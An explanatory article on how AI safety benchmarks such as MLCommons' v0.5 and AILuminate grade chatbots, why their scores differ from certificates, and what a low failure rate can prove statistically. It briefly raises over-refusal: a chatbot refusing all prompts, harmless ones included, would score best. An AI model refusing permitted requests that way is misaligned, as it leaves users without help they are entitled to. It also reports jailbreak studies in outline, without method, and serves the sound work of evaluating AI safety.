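# Why a safety benchmark score is not a safety certificate

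## What is a safety benchmark, and what does a certificate claim?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a scoring method, for measuring how often an AI system behaves unsafely. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. A tester gives the chatbot the prompts, counts the unsafe responses and reports a percentage or a grade. Developers use the results to find weaknesses in their models, and companies use them to choose a model to build into a product. Regulators are interested in them because they need a common measure.

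Certificates are older and more formal than benchmarks. In the United States a radio transmitter needs one, and the Energy Star label on a household appliance depends on one. In each case an organisation independent of the manufacturer has checked the product against written requirements and put its name to the result. A benchmark grade, such as the word "Good" next to the name of a respectable organisation, can look much like a certificate. But the work behind the grade is different, and so is what a reader may infer from it.

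### From one prompt to a grade

An invented example of a test prompt is "How do I get into my neighbour's online bank account?" A benchmark maker would file it under a hazard category, say non-violent crime, along with many others about theft and fraud. Makers can produce such prompts in bulk. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot by a consortium of companies and academics in which experts produced 43,090 prompts by writing 725 sentence fragments and inserting them into 32 templates. The same fragment could appear as a request for instructions, a boast about something the user once did, or a plea for approval.

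The tester sends the prompt to the chatbot and records the response. Suppose the chatbot declines to help with a break-in but then lists the security questions that banks ask most often and the places where people tend to leave the answers. Somebody has to decide whether that response is unsafe. Reading tens of thousands of responses by hand would take too long, so benchmark makers give most of the work to an evaluator model, a separate AI model that classifies each response as unsafe or not. Vidgen and colleagues used one evaluator model. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble of several for the full release that followed, with people checking a small percentage of the responses.

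Suppose the evaluator model classifies the bank response as unsafe. Its wording then no longer matters, because the benchmark just counts it as one unsafe response. If the category has 2,000 prompts and 30 responses are classified as unsafe, the failure rate (the share of responses classified this way) is 1.5%.

It is hard to say whether 1.5% is a lot. Vidgen and colleagues point out that even a figure of 5% does not, on its own, indicate a high or low risk. They therefore converted failure rates into grades, most of which were set relative to the failure rate of an existing model, the reference system. Only the best grade, "low risk", had a fixed threshold, at 0.1% unsafe responses or fewer. A system with at most half the reference rate was graded "moderate-low", one with two to four times that rate "moderate-high", and one with more than four times "high".

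The baseline differed by category, so the same failure rate could receive different grades. The invented chatbot's 1.5% failure rate gets "moderate-high" for non-violent crime because it is a little over twice the reference system's 0.7%. The same rate would get "high" for weapons of mass destruction, where the baseline was 0.3%, and "moderate-low" for sex-related crimes, where it was 3.0%. Vidgen and colleagues used the worst category grade as the overall grade to avoid overstating safety. A reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell what the failure rate or the baseline was.

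### The system under test

The score applies to the system under test, which is the exact model that received the prompts, along with its settings, instructions and filters. The operator of a commercial chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and may add filters that block certain requests or responses.

A bank might take the model with the 1.5% failure rate and add a system prompt telling it to do everything possible to help people regain access to their accounts. Those instructions favour answering the question about the neighbour, so the failure rate may well go up. Another company might put a filter in front of the same model to block every question about bank logins. Its failure rate on these prompts would probably fall, but some honest customers would get no help. Neither company should advertise the original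 1.5% as the failure rate of its own system.

Under MLCommons's rules for the pilot, anyone who advertises a result may not change the system prompt, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the safety features, according to Vidgen and colleagues. A tested model with a new system prompt counts as untested, and its publisher must present it that way. This is partly because the responses may change and partly because the standard may change. A model may have to meet stricter requirements in one setting than in another, even if it produces identical text in both.

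Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, treat safety as a property of the whole deployment, including the documents a model retrieves, the tools it can operate and the people who are supposed to check its work. The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how much each part contributes. But if a system prompt can alter the result, it is hard to see why a tool or a careless reviewer could not.

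### What certification involves

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international standard, provides the common vocabulary for certificates of all kinds. It defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, and certification as an attestation by a third party.

Certification requires an object, which can be a product, service, process or person, and requirements, meaning stated needs or expectations. The third party must be independent of whoever provides the object and have no interest in it as a user, which rules out both the manufacturer and the customer. The attestation also has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. ISO/IEC call a manufacturer's statement about its own product a declaration. A developer that runs a benchmark on its own chatbot and announces that the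 chatbot meets some safety requirement has issued a declaration at most.

Testing comes earlier in the process. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explain that testing produces information about whether an object fulfils requirements but does not include an attestation. Somebody must still review the results, decide whether they suffice and issue the statement. The invented chatbot has only been tested. Nobody wrote down in advance what failure rate would be acceptable for a bank's customer service or has decided that 1.5% meets the requirement.

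A certificate can also cover less than people think. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because the heating element may be the dangerous part. A certifier could apply the cord standard correctly and issue a valid certificate, and the pot could still start a fire. The certifier vouches that the pot meets the stated requirements within the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC add that this assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee.

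Products and factories change after the test, so many certification schemes include surveillance, the systematic repetition of checks to keep the certificate's claim valid. Under US rules for radio transmitters, for example, certifying bodies must obtain samples from the supplier or the market, check them, and report to the Federal Communications Commission every year.

Certificates can also expire. Those for management systems, the arrangements an organisation uses to handle matters such as quality or information security, follow a three-year cycle. Some certifiers issued them with a one-year expiry date and no date that matched the cycle, partly to make sure clients paid for the next round of checks. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, held in *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) that this did not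 conform to the standard.

If a product stops meeting the requirements, the body that issued the certificate can suspend the certificate, which restricts it temporarily, or withdraw it. The definition of certification does not include surveillance, and Carnahan and Phelps note that some programmes treat it as optional. A certificate with no follow-up is therefore still valid as a certificate, though weaker than one with surveillance.

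MLCommons has some comparable powers over its scores. The pilot's rules allowed it to permanently ban a system whose publisher broke them, and required publishers to label results from retired versions of the test as obsolete. These powers protect the integrity of the test, but they don't require anyone to check how the chatbot behaves with customers six months later.

### Assessments, audits and safety cases

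Safety assessments, audits and safety cases lie between a test result and a certificate. A safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the relevant evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence can include a benchmark score, expert attempts to break the system and records of past incidents. An audit is a process of gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It lets a critic see which evidence supports each claim.

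| | What the claim is | What it covers | How long it holds | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A certain share of responses counted as unsafe | The exact system under test, on one version of a fixed set of prompts | It describes the test run and promises nothing about later behaviour | Whoever ran the test, for running it properly |
| Safety assessment | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The system in its setting, with its users and safeguards | Until the system, its use or the evidence changes | The organisation that makes the judgement, often the developer or the operator |
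| Certificate | The object fulfils stated requirements | Whatever falls within the scope of the attestation | Until expiry, if the scheme sets a date, or until suspension or withdrawal | The independent body that issued it |

### Why safety is harder to benchmark than capability

Most AI benchmarks measure what a model can do. A typical one gives the model grade-school math word problems and counts how many of its answers match the correct number. The correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking or why.

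Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety benchmarks differ in kind from capability benchmarks, because they involve a judgement about what counts as harm as well as a description of performance. They compare OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with its GPT-5 (2025). GPT-5 is better by any descriptive measure, yet one may judge it worse on safety because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. The ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor would also be useful to a poisoner.

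Whether an answer is safe depends partly on who is asking, and a prompt reveals little about that. A crime novelist or a thief could type the question about the neighbour's bank account. Vidgen and colleagues discuss a more troubling example: "What games do 15 year old boys like?" A parent might ask this before a birthday, or a predator might ask it to approach a child. The researchers left such prompts out of the pilot and kept to clear-cut ones that do not rely heavily on context. This was a sensible way to get a test that a machine can score, but it removed the cases in which safety depends most on the user.

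The standards a product should meet also depend on its purpose. A chatbot that suggests remedies in a doctor's office has to meet different standards from one that helps people write fiction, and educational advice for children needs different safeguards from advice for adults. A single failure rate cannot reflect all these standards, because the same response may pass one and fail another.

Even when the setting is fixed, people disagree about what counts as harmful. To check their evaluator model, Vidgen and colleagues had three trained annotators use written guidelines to label 1,320 responses as unsafe or not unsafe. All three agreed on 85.4%, which is very high for this kind of work. The evaluator model had flagged half of the sample, so it probably contained more hard cases than an ordinary run would. Still, the annotators disagreed on about one response in seven, even though the prompts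 were chosen to be clear-cut. That is a lot of disagreement relative to a failure rate of 1.5%.

Researchers discuss these difficulties in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe personality directly and use questionnaires instead. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break it down into narrower questions, several of which apply to the invented fraud test. Do the prompts represent all the important parts of the problem, or do they cover bank logins and leave out fake investment schemes? Do they resemble what fraudsters really type? Does the result predict how the chatbot will behave in use?

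The same questions apply to capability benchmarks. "Reasoning" is not a settled concept, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how AI researchers commonly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A mathematics test, however, at least has correct answers that people can refer to when they disagree about what it measures.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences, with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. They noted that benchmarks of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values) in particular often aim at contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. A certifier who wanted to require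 harmlessness would first have to settle on a definition, and then show that the test measured it.

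## How did the MLCommons safety benchmark document its own limits?

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine learning that began in 2018. In late 2023 it set up a working group on AI safety, whose weekly meetings typically had more than 100 participants. The group published version 0.5 of its benchmark in April 2024 and called it a "proof of concept" (AIwire, *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept*, 2024).

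Vidgen and colleagues wrote in the executive summary of the accompanying paper that v0.5 "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They repeated this in the introduction and added later that the grades carry no meaningful signal about a system's safety. They had released v0.5 to explain their approach and collect comments. Version 1.0, due by the end of the year, was meant to provide meaningful insights. All but one of their reasons for caution were problems that more work on the unfinished benchmark could fix.

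### What v0.5 tested

The benchmark covered only one use case, an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a good result does not automatically extend to financial advice, therapy or customer service. A bank could therefore have learned little from even a perfect score about a chatbot that helps customers regain access to their accounts.

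The prompts represent three kinds of user. The typical adult means no harm but may stray onto a dangerous subject. The malicious adult wants to hurt others, and the vulnerable adult is at risk of suicide or self-harm. The last two ask basic questions and know almost nothing about getting around a model's safeguards.

The group interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 hazard lists to decide which dangers to test. It settled on 13 categories and wrote prompts for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It left specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content for later.

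The benchmark's 43,090 prompts were built from 725 sentence fragments, so each fragment appears in about 59 prompts on average. The prompts are also spread very unevenly across categories. Hate has 27,250, nearly two thirds of the total, largely because the templates inserted the names of different groups into the same sentences, while suicide and self-harm has 1,810. The repetition had a purpose, since a model that refuses a direct question about running a scam may still praise a user who boasts of having run one. But putting the same fragment into another template does not add a new kind of danger, and the researchers acknowledged that their method produced little diversity.

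Every test consists of one prompt and one response. The researchers knew that real conversations are longer, but these are much harder to score automatically because the second prompt has to fit the model's first response. They also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

The group gave the prompts to 13 openly available chat models from 11 providers, all released between March 2023 and February 2024, and collected 560,170 responses. Vidgen and colleagues say they left the models' names out of the published results because the benchmark had many limitations and they did not want to draw attention to any one model's strengths or weaknesses. This was probably a better safeguard than any of the written warnings, because a company can't advertise a score published without its model's name.

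### The limitations section

The paper lists six limitations, the first of which is limited scope. Besides being limited in language, region, use case and users, the benchmark does not check whether a model refuses harmless requests, which researchers call false refusal. A chatbot that answered all 43,090 prompts with "I can't help with that" would presumably have received the best possible grade. The prompts from typical users would have been suitable for detecting this problem, but the group lacked the resources to check the responses for false refusals.

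The list of hazards is incomplete too. Besides the six categories without prompts, the researchers had not tested security, such as whether a system keeps private data confidential. They also tried to make each prompt fit exactly one category, which left odd gaps. For example, the weapons prompts leave out terrorism, even though much of the worry about weapons of mass destruction concerns terrorists.

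The third limit is that the tests are simple by design. The prompts are short and unambiguous, don't depend on current events and contain no specialist vocabulary. Leaving out the vocabulary let MLCommons publish everything without teaching anyone how to do harm. It also means no prompt resembles a question from someone who already knows a lot about explosives. Vidgen and colleagues accept that this makes the benchmark less relevant to sophisticated users.

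They also note that the evaluator model makes mistakes, some of which could result in a wrong grade. The fifth limitation concerns temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The researchers set it to 0.01 so that repeat tests would give similar results. At a higher temperature, the same models might produce a larger share of unsafe responses, so a developer who raises it to get livelier answers can't assume that the measured failure rate still applies.

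### Finding only a lack of safety

The last limitation Vidgen and colleagues describe is that the benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can identify a lack of safety but not safety itself. A good result does not mean that a system is safe, "only that we have not identified safety weaknesses".

The phrase may confuse readers with a medical background. Doctors define a test's negative predictive value as the probability that a patient with a clear result is healthy, so a high value makes a clear result reassuring. Vidgen's group means nearly the opposite, that a clear result on this benchmark should not reassure anybody.

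If a chatbot responds to one of the prompts with a workable plan for an online scam, and a person confirms that the plan is harmful, this shows that the chatbot will help with a scam under those conditions, however well it behaves on every other prompt. If the chatbot refuses all 2,530 prompts about non-violent crime, the tester has learned only how it responds to those 2,530 sentences, which were made from 120 fragments. The tester still doesn't know how it would respond to a scam that none of the experts thought of, in the fourth message of a conversation, or in French.

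Each of the other limitations therefore describes a place where a weakness could exist without the benchmark finding it. Testing more languages, more hazards and longer conversations would shrink the untested area but could not eliminate it, because there is no limit to what people can type. The authors promise improvements in later versions for most of the other limitations, but for this one they promise guidance on how to interpret the results.

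No test can prove that a model is safe, but a pass still counts for something. The paper suggests that v0.5 can be viewed as a minimum standard, since there are almost no uses in which a model should justify violence or help someone find child abuse material. It is similar to an eyesight test for drivers, where failing is a good reason to keep someone off the road, but passing only means that the person can go on to learn to drive.

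How far a passing result generalizes beyond the tested prompts depends on how well those prompts represent what people actually ask. Vidgen and colleagues tried to write plausible prompts, but they concede that the match with real-world use could be quite low because reliable data about harms from AI did not exist.

The paper also warns that users of the benchmark "could easily misinterpret this", even though it tells people not to use the benchmark to assess safety at all. The grade names don't help. The best grade is called "low risk", or "low (absolute) risk" in full, but it means only that at most 0.1% of responses to a particular set of prompts were unsafe. A reader who takes "low risk" at face value will draw a conclusion that the limitations section says the benchmark cannot support.

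### Risk levels relative to a reference

The working group considered dozens of proposals for the grades. Fixed thresholds would have been easy to understand, but nobody had evidence for where to set them, and the right threshold for child abuse material is presumably stricter than for shoplifting. Ranking the systems against one another would have graded a safe model too low in a strong field and a dangerous one too high in a weak field.

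So the group kept a fixed cutoff for the lowest of the five risk levels and defined the other four relative to a reference system, whose level of safety is at least known to be achievable. In each hazard category, the group used whichever of three candidate models had the highest failure rate as the reference, which made the baseline lenient.

The rule that a system's worst category decides its overall grade was strict by comparison. Under this rule, five of the 13 systems were high risk, four moderate, four moderate-low and none low. Three were high risk in every category. Many systems also responded unsafely more often to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones, which suggests that the typical users' prompts were an easier test.

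According to a footnote to the grading table, the group considered using stars, letter grades and metals but rejected them out of concern that people were more likely to misinterpret them. The footnote doesn't elaborate, but gold medals and five-star ratings are forms of praise, while a grade such as "moderate risk" at least mentions risk.

### AILuminate v1.0

MLCommons launched version 1.0 of the benchmark in December 2024 under the name AILuminate. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the working group planned to keep updating it. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson described its subject as "AI product safety", meaning practical, near-term hazards to users or from users. The benchmark did not aim to cover concerns such as models becoming too autonomous.

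In April 2024, the MLCommons group told everyone not to use the benchmark to assess safety. That instruction was absent from the paper that followed in 2025. In it, Ghosh and colleagues say the single overall grade is meant to help people without technical training make yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use.

MLCommons now named the systems, listing 15 on its public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. No system was rated "Excellent". Four were rated "Very Good", including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b. Eight were rated "Good", including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two were rated "Fair". The only "Poor" rating went to OLMo, an older model from a nonprofit, which MLCommons had included as a control because its makers had done less to optimise it for safety.

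Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, scored "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter that moderates its output. The company's smaller Ministral 8B shows the same difference. Reporting only that Mistral Large scored "Good" leaves out that the grade depended on the filter.

Three outside suppliers also produced 24,000 new prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard category, so hate prompts no longer dominate. MLCommons keeps the official half secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, and also keeps the exact make-up of its evaluator models confidential. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders can no longer inspect the prompts that determine a grade. Vidgen and colleagues had foreseen that hidden prompts might reduce trust in the benchmark.

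The 12 hazard categories now cover all 13 on the earlier list, with elections folded into specialised advice. But a category may not cover everything its name suggests. For specialised advice, the evaluation guidelines cover whether a response gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass. Ghosh and colleagues themselves mention inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out.

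The grades changed their names more than their method:

| Failure rate of the system | v0.5 | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% | Low risk | Excellent |
| At most half the reference rate | Moderate-low risk | Very Good |
| Similar to the reference rate | Moderate risk | Good (more than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times) |
| Substantially higher | Moderate-high risk (2 to 4 times) | Fair (1.5 to 3 times) |
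| Far higher | High risk (more than 4 times) | Poor (3 times or more) |

The bottom grade is slightly harder to avoid than before, but a system that performs about as well as the reference was previously rated "moderate risk" and is now rated "Good". The grades from "Poor" to "Excellent" closely resemble a school report, even though they aren't letters, stars or metals, so the concern in the 2024 footnote seems to apply to them too.

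MLCommons has not defined "Good" consistently either. One answer in its FAQ describes the grade as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art, and the next describes it as the "minimum acceptable" level. The calculation may support the first description, but it can't support the second, because nobody has established that the reference system's failure rate is acceptable for any use.

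The rule for the overall grade also became more lenient. The worst category used to decide the grade, but now it is based on all the responses pooled together. Suppose a reference system fails on 1% of the prompts in every category, while a chatbot fails on 0.5% in eleven categories and on 8% in suicide and self-harm. With 1,000 prompts per category, the chatbot gives 135 unsafe responses out of 12,000, or about 1.1%, so its overall grade is "Good". Its grade for suicide and self-harm is "Poor", because it fails there at eight times the reference rate. Under the v0.5 rule, its overall grade would have been the lowest on the scale. A buyer who opens the detailed report will see the "Poor" grade, but the overall grade is meant for people who want a single answer.

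### Which limits went away

Taking the limitations of April 2024 one by one, AILuminate v1.0 removed some of them and kept most:

| Limit of v0.5 | Status in v1.0 |
|---|---|
| English only | Remained at launch |
| Western European and North American setting | Largely remained. The prompts and guidelines follow US cultural norms |
| One use case | Remained |
| No test of false refusals | Remained |
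| Prompts for seven of 13 hazard categories | Removed |
| Only unsophisticated users | Partly removed. About half the prompts come from users who know some basic tricks, but none from expert attackers |
| Single turns | Remained |
| Prompts built from a few hundred fragments | Largely removed, though the prompts are still artificial |
| Errors by the evaluator model | Remained, with several models in place of one |
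| Unusually low temperature | Removed. Test settings must match the default or recommended ones |
| Finds only a lack of safety | Remained |

The benchmark did not use expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues write that an expert who adapted techniques to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. They report a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a company that works on such attacks, in which automatic revision raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A technique that worked on one system was often much less effective against another. This suggests that a fixed list of prompts, even a very long one, is the wrong way to measure resistance to such attacks.

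The v1.0 paper lists seven limitations, several repeated from v0.5 and some new. The uncertainty around a result can span more than one grade, so a system graded "Good" might belong in the grade above or below. The category grades also assume that an unsafe response belongs to the same hazard category as its prompt, which the authors know to be false. For example, if a prompt about defamation leads to a response that defames nobody but explains how to commit fraud, the benchmark counts it under defamation.

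None of the seven items repeats the earlier statement that the benchmark can identify only a lack of safety. The nearest equivalent is in the executive summary, where Ghosh and colleagues write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". This is true but weaker, because a reader can accept it and still take a "Very Good" grade as strong evidence of safety. The 2024 wording explicitly ruled out that reading. The results page is somewhat clearer, with text below the grades explaining that a good grade means a system has low risk, or lower risk than the reference, within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free".

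An appendix to the MLCommons paper lists ways a benchmark can mislead people. For example, users may not read disclaimers, may misunderstand the scope, or may be unable to connect the score with how a system is likely to behave in the real world. According to the appendix, MLCommons had adopted one measure against misunderstandings of scope, a prominent display of what users should and should not rely on. It had not adopted another, a prominent statement that the benchmark covers only a small part of the possible inputs, which was perhaps the disclaimer closest to the abandoned sixth limitation.

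### The same system with different grades

For every grade except "Excellent", AILuminate divides the system's failure rate by that of the reference system, so the same responses can get different grades depending on the reference. If a chatbot has a failure rate of 1.4% and the reference system has a rate of 3%, the ratio is about 0.47, which is below 0.5, and the chatbot is graded "Very Good". With a reference rate of 1%, the ratio would be 1.4 and the grade "Good". With a reference rate of 0.4%, the ratio would be 3.5 and the grade "Poor".

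MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small enough for many people to run, and uses the higher of their two failure rates as its reference. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this ensures that at least two accessible systems receive "Good" or better. This would be true even if every system on the market were terrible, because grades below "Excellent" depend only on how a system compares with the reference.

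A relative grade helps a buyer choosing between two chatbots, who mostly needs to know which did better on the same test. It also reduces the effect of some evaluator errors. If the evaluator models flag too many harmless responses, they inflate the failure rates of both the system and the reference, so the ratio changes less than the percentages do. And as small open models become safer, the standard rises without a committee agreeing on a new threshold.

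Because the standard rises as other models improve, a chatbot unchanged since December 2024 may drop from "Good" to "Fair". Two systems graded "Good" against different references may also have quite different failure rates. A grade therefore means little without the benchmark version. MLCommons includes how long a score remains valid among its frequently asked questions, but replies only that every official score belongs to a specific release.

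### Later releases, and another v0.5

Version 1.1 added French in February 2025. According to the press release in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), companies could immediately use the benchmark's analysis of chatbot risk in their decisions. But in its questions and answers for the same version, MLCommons tells purchasers and others not to rely solely on the benchmark and to carry out their own checks, including assessments by qualified third parties. It adds that the benchmark is intended to show relative levels of safety and does not guarantee that a particular system is safe or reliable. The two statements are compatible, since a company can use a grade immediately without relying on it alone, but a purchasing manager is more likely to see the press release.

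In May 2025 MLCommons (2025) announced a proof of concept for Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM, an Indian industry association, to develop benchmarks in Hindi. As of June 2026, MLCommons listed Chinese among the languages at the top of its overview page but further down described both Chinese and Hindi as in development. Public results were available in English and French.

MLCommons has also used the version number 0.5 again, for a separate jailbreak benchmark that compares a system's performance on ordinary unsafe prompts with its performance under attack. It introduced the benchmark in a post titled *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In the accompanying questions and answers, however, MLCommons calls it a draft release focused on validating the method, and warns that the evaluator's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". When asked whether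 companies can use the benchmark for regulatory compliance, MLCommons refers to its draft status and says that version 1.0 will be more reliable. MLCommons planned that version for the first quarter of 2026, but the overview page still showed the draft in June.

As in April 2024, the results are anonymous. They also show how far a relative scale can move. On MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the "Good" band covers unsafe response rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system that responded unsafely to one prompt in five would be rated "Good". Evaluator errors may account for part of these high rates, but a reader who saw only the word "Good" would be unlikely to guess that it could include them.

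Other parts of the AILuminate family are at an earlier stage. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes what two workstreams aim to build, one on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as chat, and one on systems that handle images. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The announcement describes the program as a commitment to build a mechanism for evaluating reliability, although "assurance" is a term from auditing and certification.

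## What can a low failure rate prove?

One confirmed unsafe response proves that a chatbot has a fault, but no number of safe responses can prove that it has none. Vidgen and colleagues described this as "negative predictive power", a phrase older than AI safety benchmarks. It appears in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), a paper about making small changes to a test example to see whether a model's answer changes when it should. Passing such a test can't confirm that a model would handle every change correctly, because nobody can label every possible variation. *HateCheck* (2020), a test for hate speech detectors, also used the phrase and added that this limit applies to some extent to every finite test. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) then applied the phrase to chatbots.

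A chatbot buyer would rather know what share of the systems that pass are safe, which is the equivalent of what doctors call a test's negative predictive value.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose there are 100 chatbots and half are seriously flawed. A benchmark catches 60% of the flawed ones and never fails a sound one. It will then fail 30 chatbots and pass 70, of which 50 are sound and 20 flawed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

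P(flawed, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

A pass lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 50% to 29% (a negative predictive value of 71%). That is useful to someone choosing between chatbots, but more than a quarter of the chatbots that pass would still have a serious flaw.

The share of flawed systems that a benchmark catches, 60% in this example, is normally unknown. If the benchmark catches only 10% of the 50 flawed systems, 45 of the 95 systems that pass are flawed, and a pass gives the buyer almost no information. If it catches 95%, only about 5% of the systems that pass are flawed. Benchmarks with any of these three catch rates could report the same clean result for the same chatbot.

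A low failure rate can mean that a chatbot has few serious flaws or that the benchmark misses them. To find out which, you would need to run the benchmark on a collection of chatbots known to have serious flaws of the kinds you care about. MLCommons did something like this when it included OLMo as a control, and OLMo got the worst grade. But OLMo is only one model, and it had little safety training, which made its flaws easy to detect. Its grade doesn't show how often the benchmark would miss a subtler problem.

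The assumption that 50% of the chatbots are flawed is also a guess. If only ten of the 100 were flawed, the original benchmark would pass 94 chatbots, and four of those, about 4%, would be flawed. So two people who agree about the test can still disagree about what a pass means if they start with different guesses about how many chatbots are flawed.

### No failures in n tests

A failure rate is more informative than a pass or a fail. Suppose a system responds unsafely to a share p of all the prompts a test could use, and the test draws n of those prompts independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

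If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. With no failures on 300 prompts, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure. For a system with no failures on the 100 prompts of *SimpleSafetyTests*, the bound is 3%.

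*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a chatbot fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of no failures on the set.

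A system that passes all 1,000 of AILuminate's official prompts in a hazard category could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, three times the cutoff for "Excellent". The evidence for the overall grade is stronger, because passing all 12,000 prompts would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.025%.

When a system fails on some prompts, as most do, the usual tool is the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary if the tester drew a new set of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score. For a failure rate p on n independent prompts, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The invented chatbot from earlier, with 30 unsafe responses to 2,000 prompts, has a failure rate of 1.5% and a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 2%. Under the v0.5 rules, it received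 a grade of "moderate-high" because its failure rate was above 1.4%, twice the reference system's 0.7%. That boundary is well inside the interval, so another 2,000 prompts of the same kind could easily have produced a grade of "moderate".

### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent prompts, but v0.5's prompts weren't independent. Its 43,090 prompts came from 725 sentence fragments, about 59 prompts per fragment. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to run an online scam will probably also refuse when the user rephrases the question as an order, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

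Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. When ρ = 0, every prompt counts as a full observation, and when ρ = 1, all the prompts made from one fragment count as a single observation.

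If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is about 30, and the 43,090 prompts carry about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures then rises from 0.007% to 0.2%. Adding templates would barely lower this bound, because at this correlation the prompts built from one fragment can never carry more information than two independent prompts.

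The evidence is weaker for individual categories. The 2,530 prompts on non-violent crime came from 120 fragments and would provide about as much evidence as 230 independent prompts. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as 1.3%, which is 13 times the cutoff for "low risk". The 26,530 hate prompts from malicious users came from 65 fragments and would provide as much evidence as 130 independent prompts at most.

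The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which made its 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. With that value, v0.5 would be worth about 2,700 independent prompts. But the study was not about safety, and its groups were different. Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large on one reading test and only 10% larger on another, so a value from another test is not a good substitute for measuring the correlation on the benchmark itself.

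Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number of prompts into formulas for independent trials gives only a rough approximation. Still, similar prompts clearly make a run with no failures more likely at any given failure rate. AILuminate v1.0 probably has less of this problem, but some may remain. Ghosh and colleagues let suppliers write variants of a new prompt as long as they were not essentially the same prompt.

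### Many attempts

A failure rate describes a single attempt, but people can try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe response, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. A popular chatbot gets that many requests quickly.

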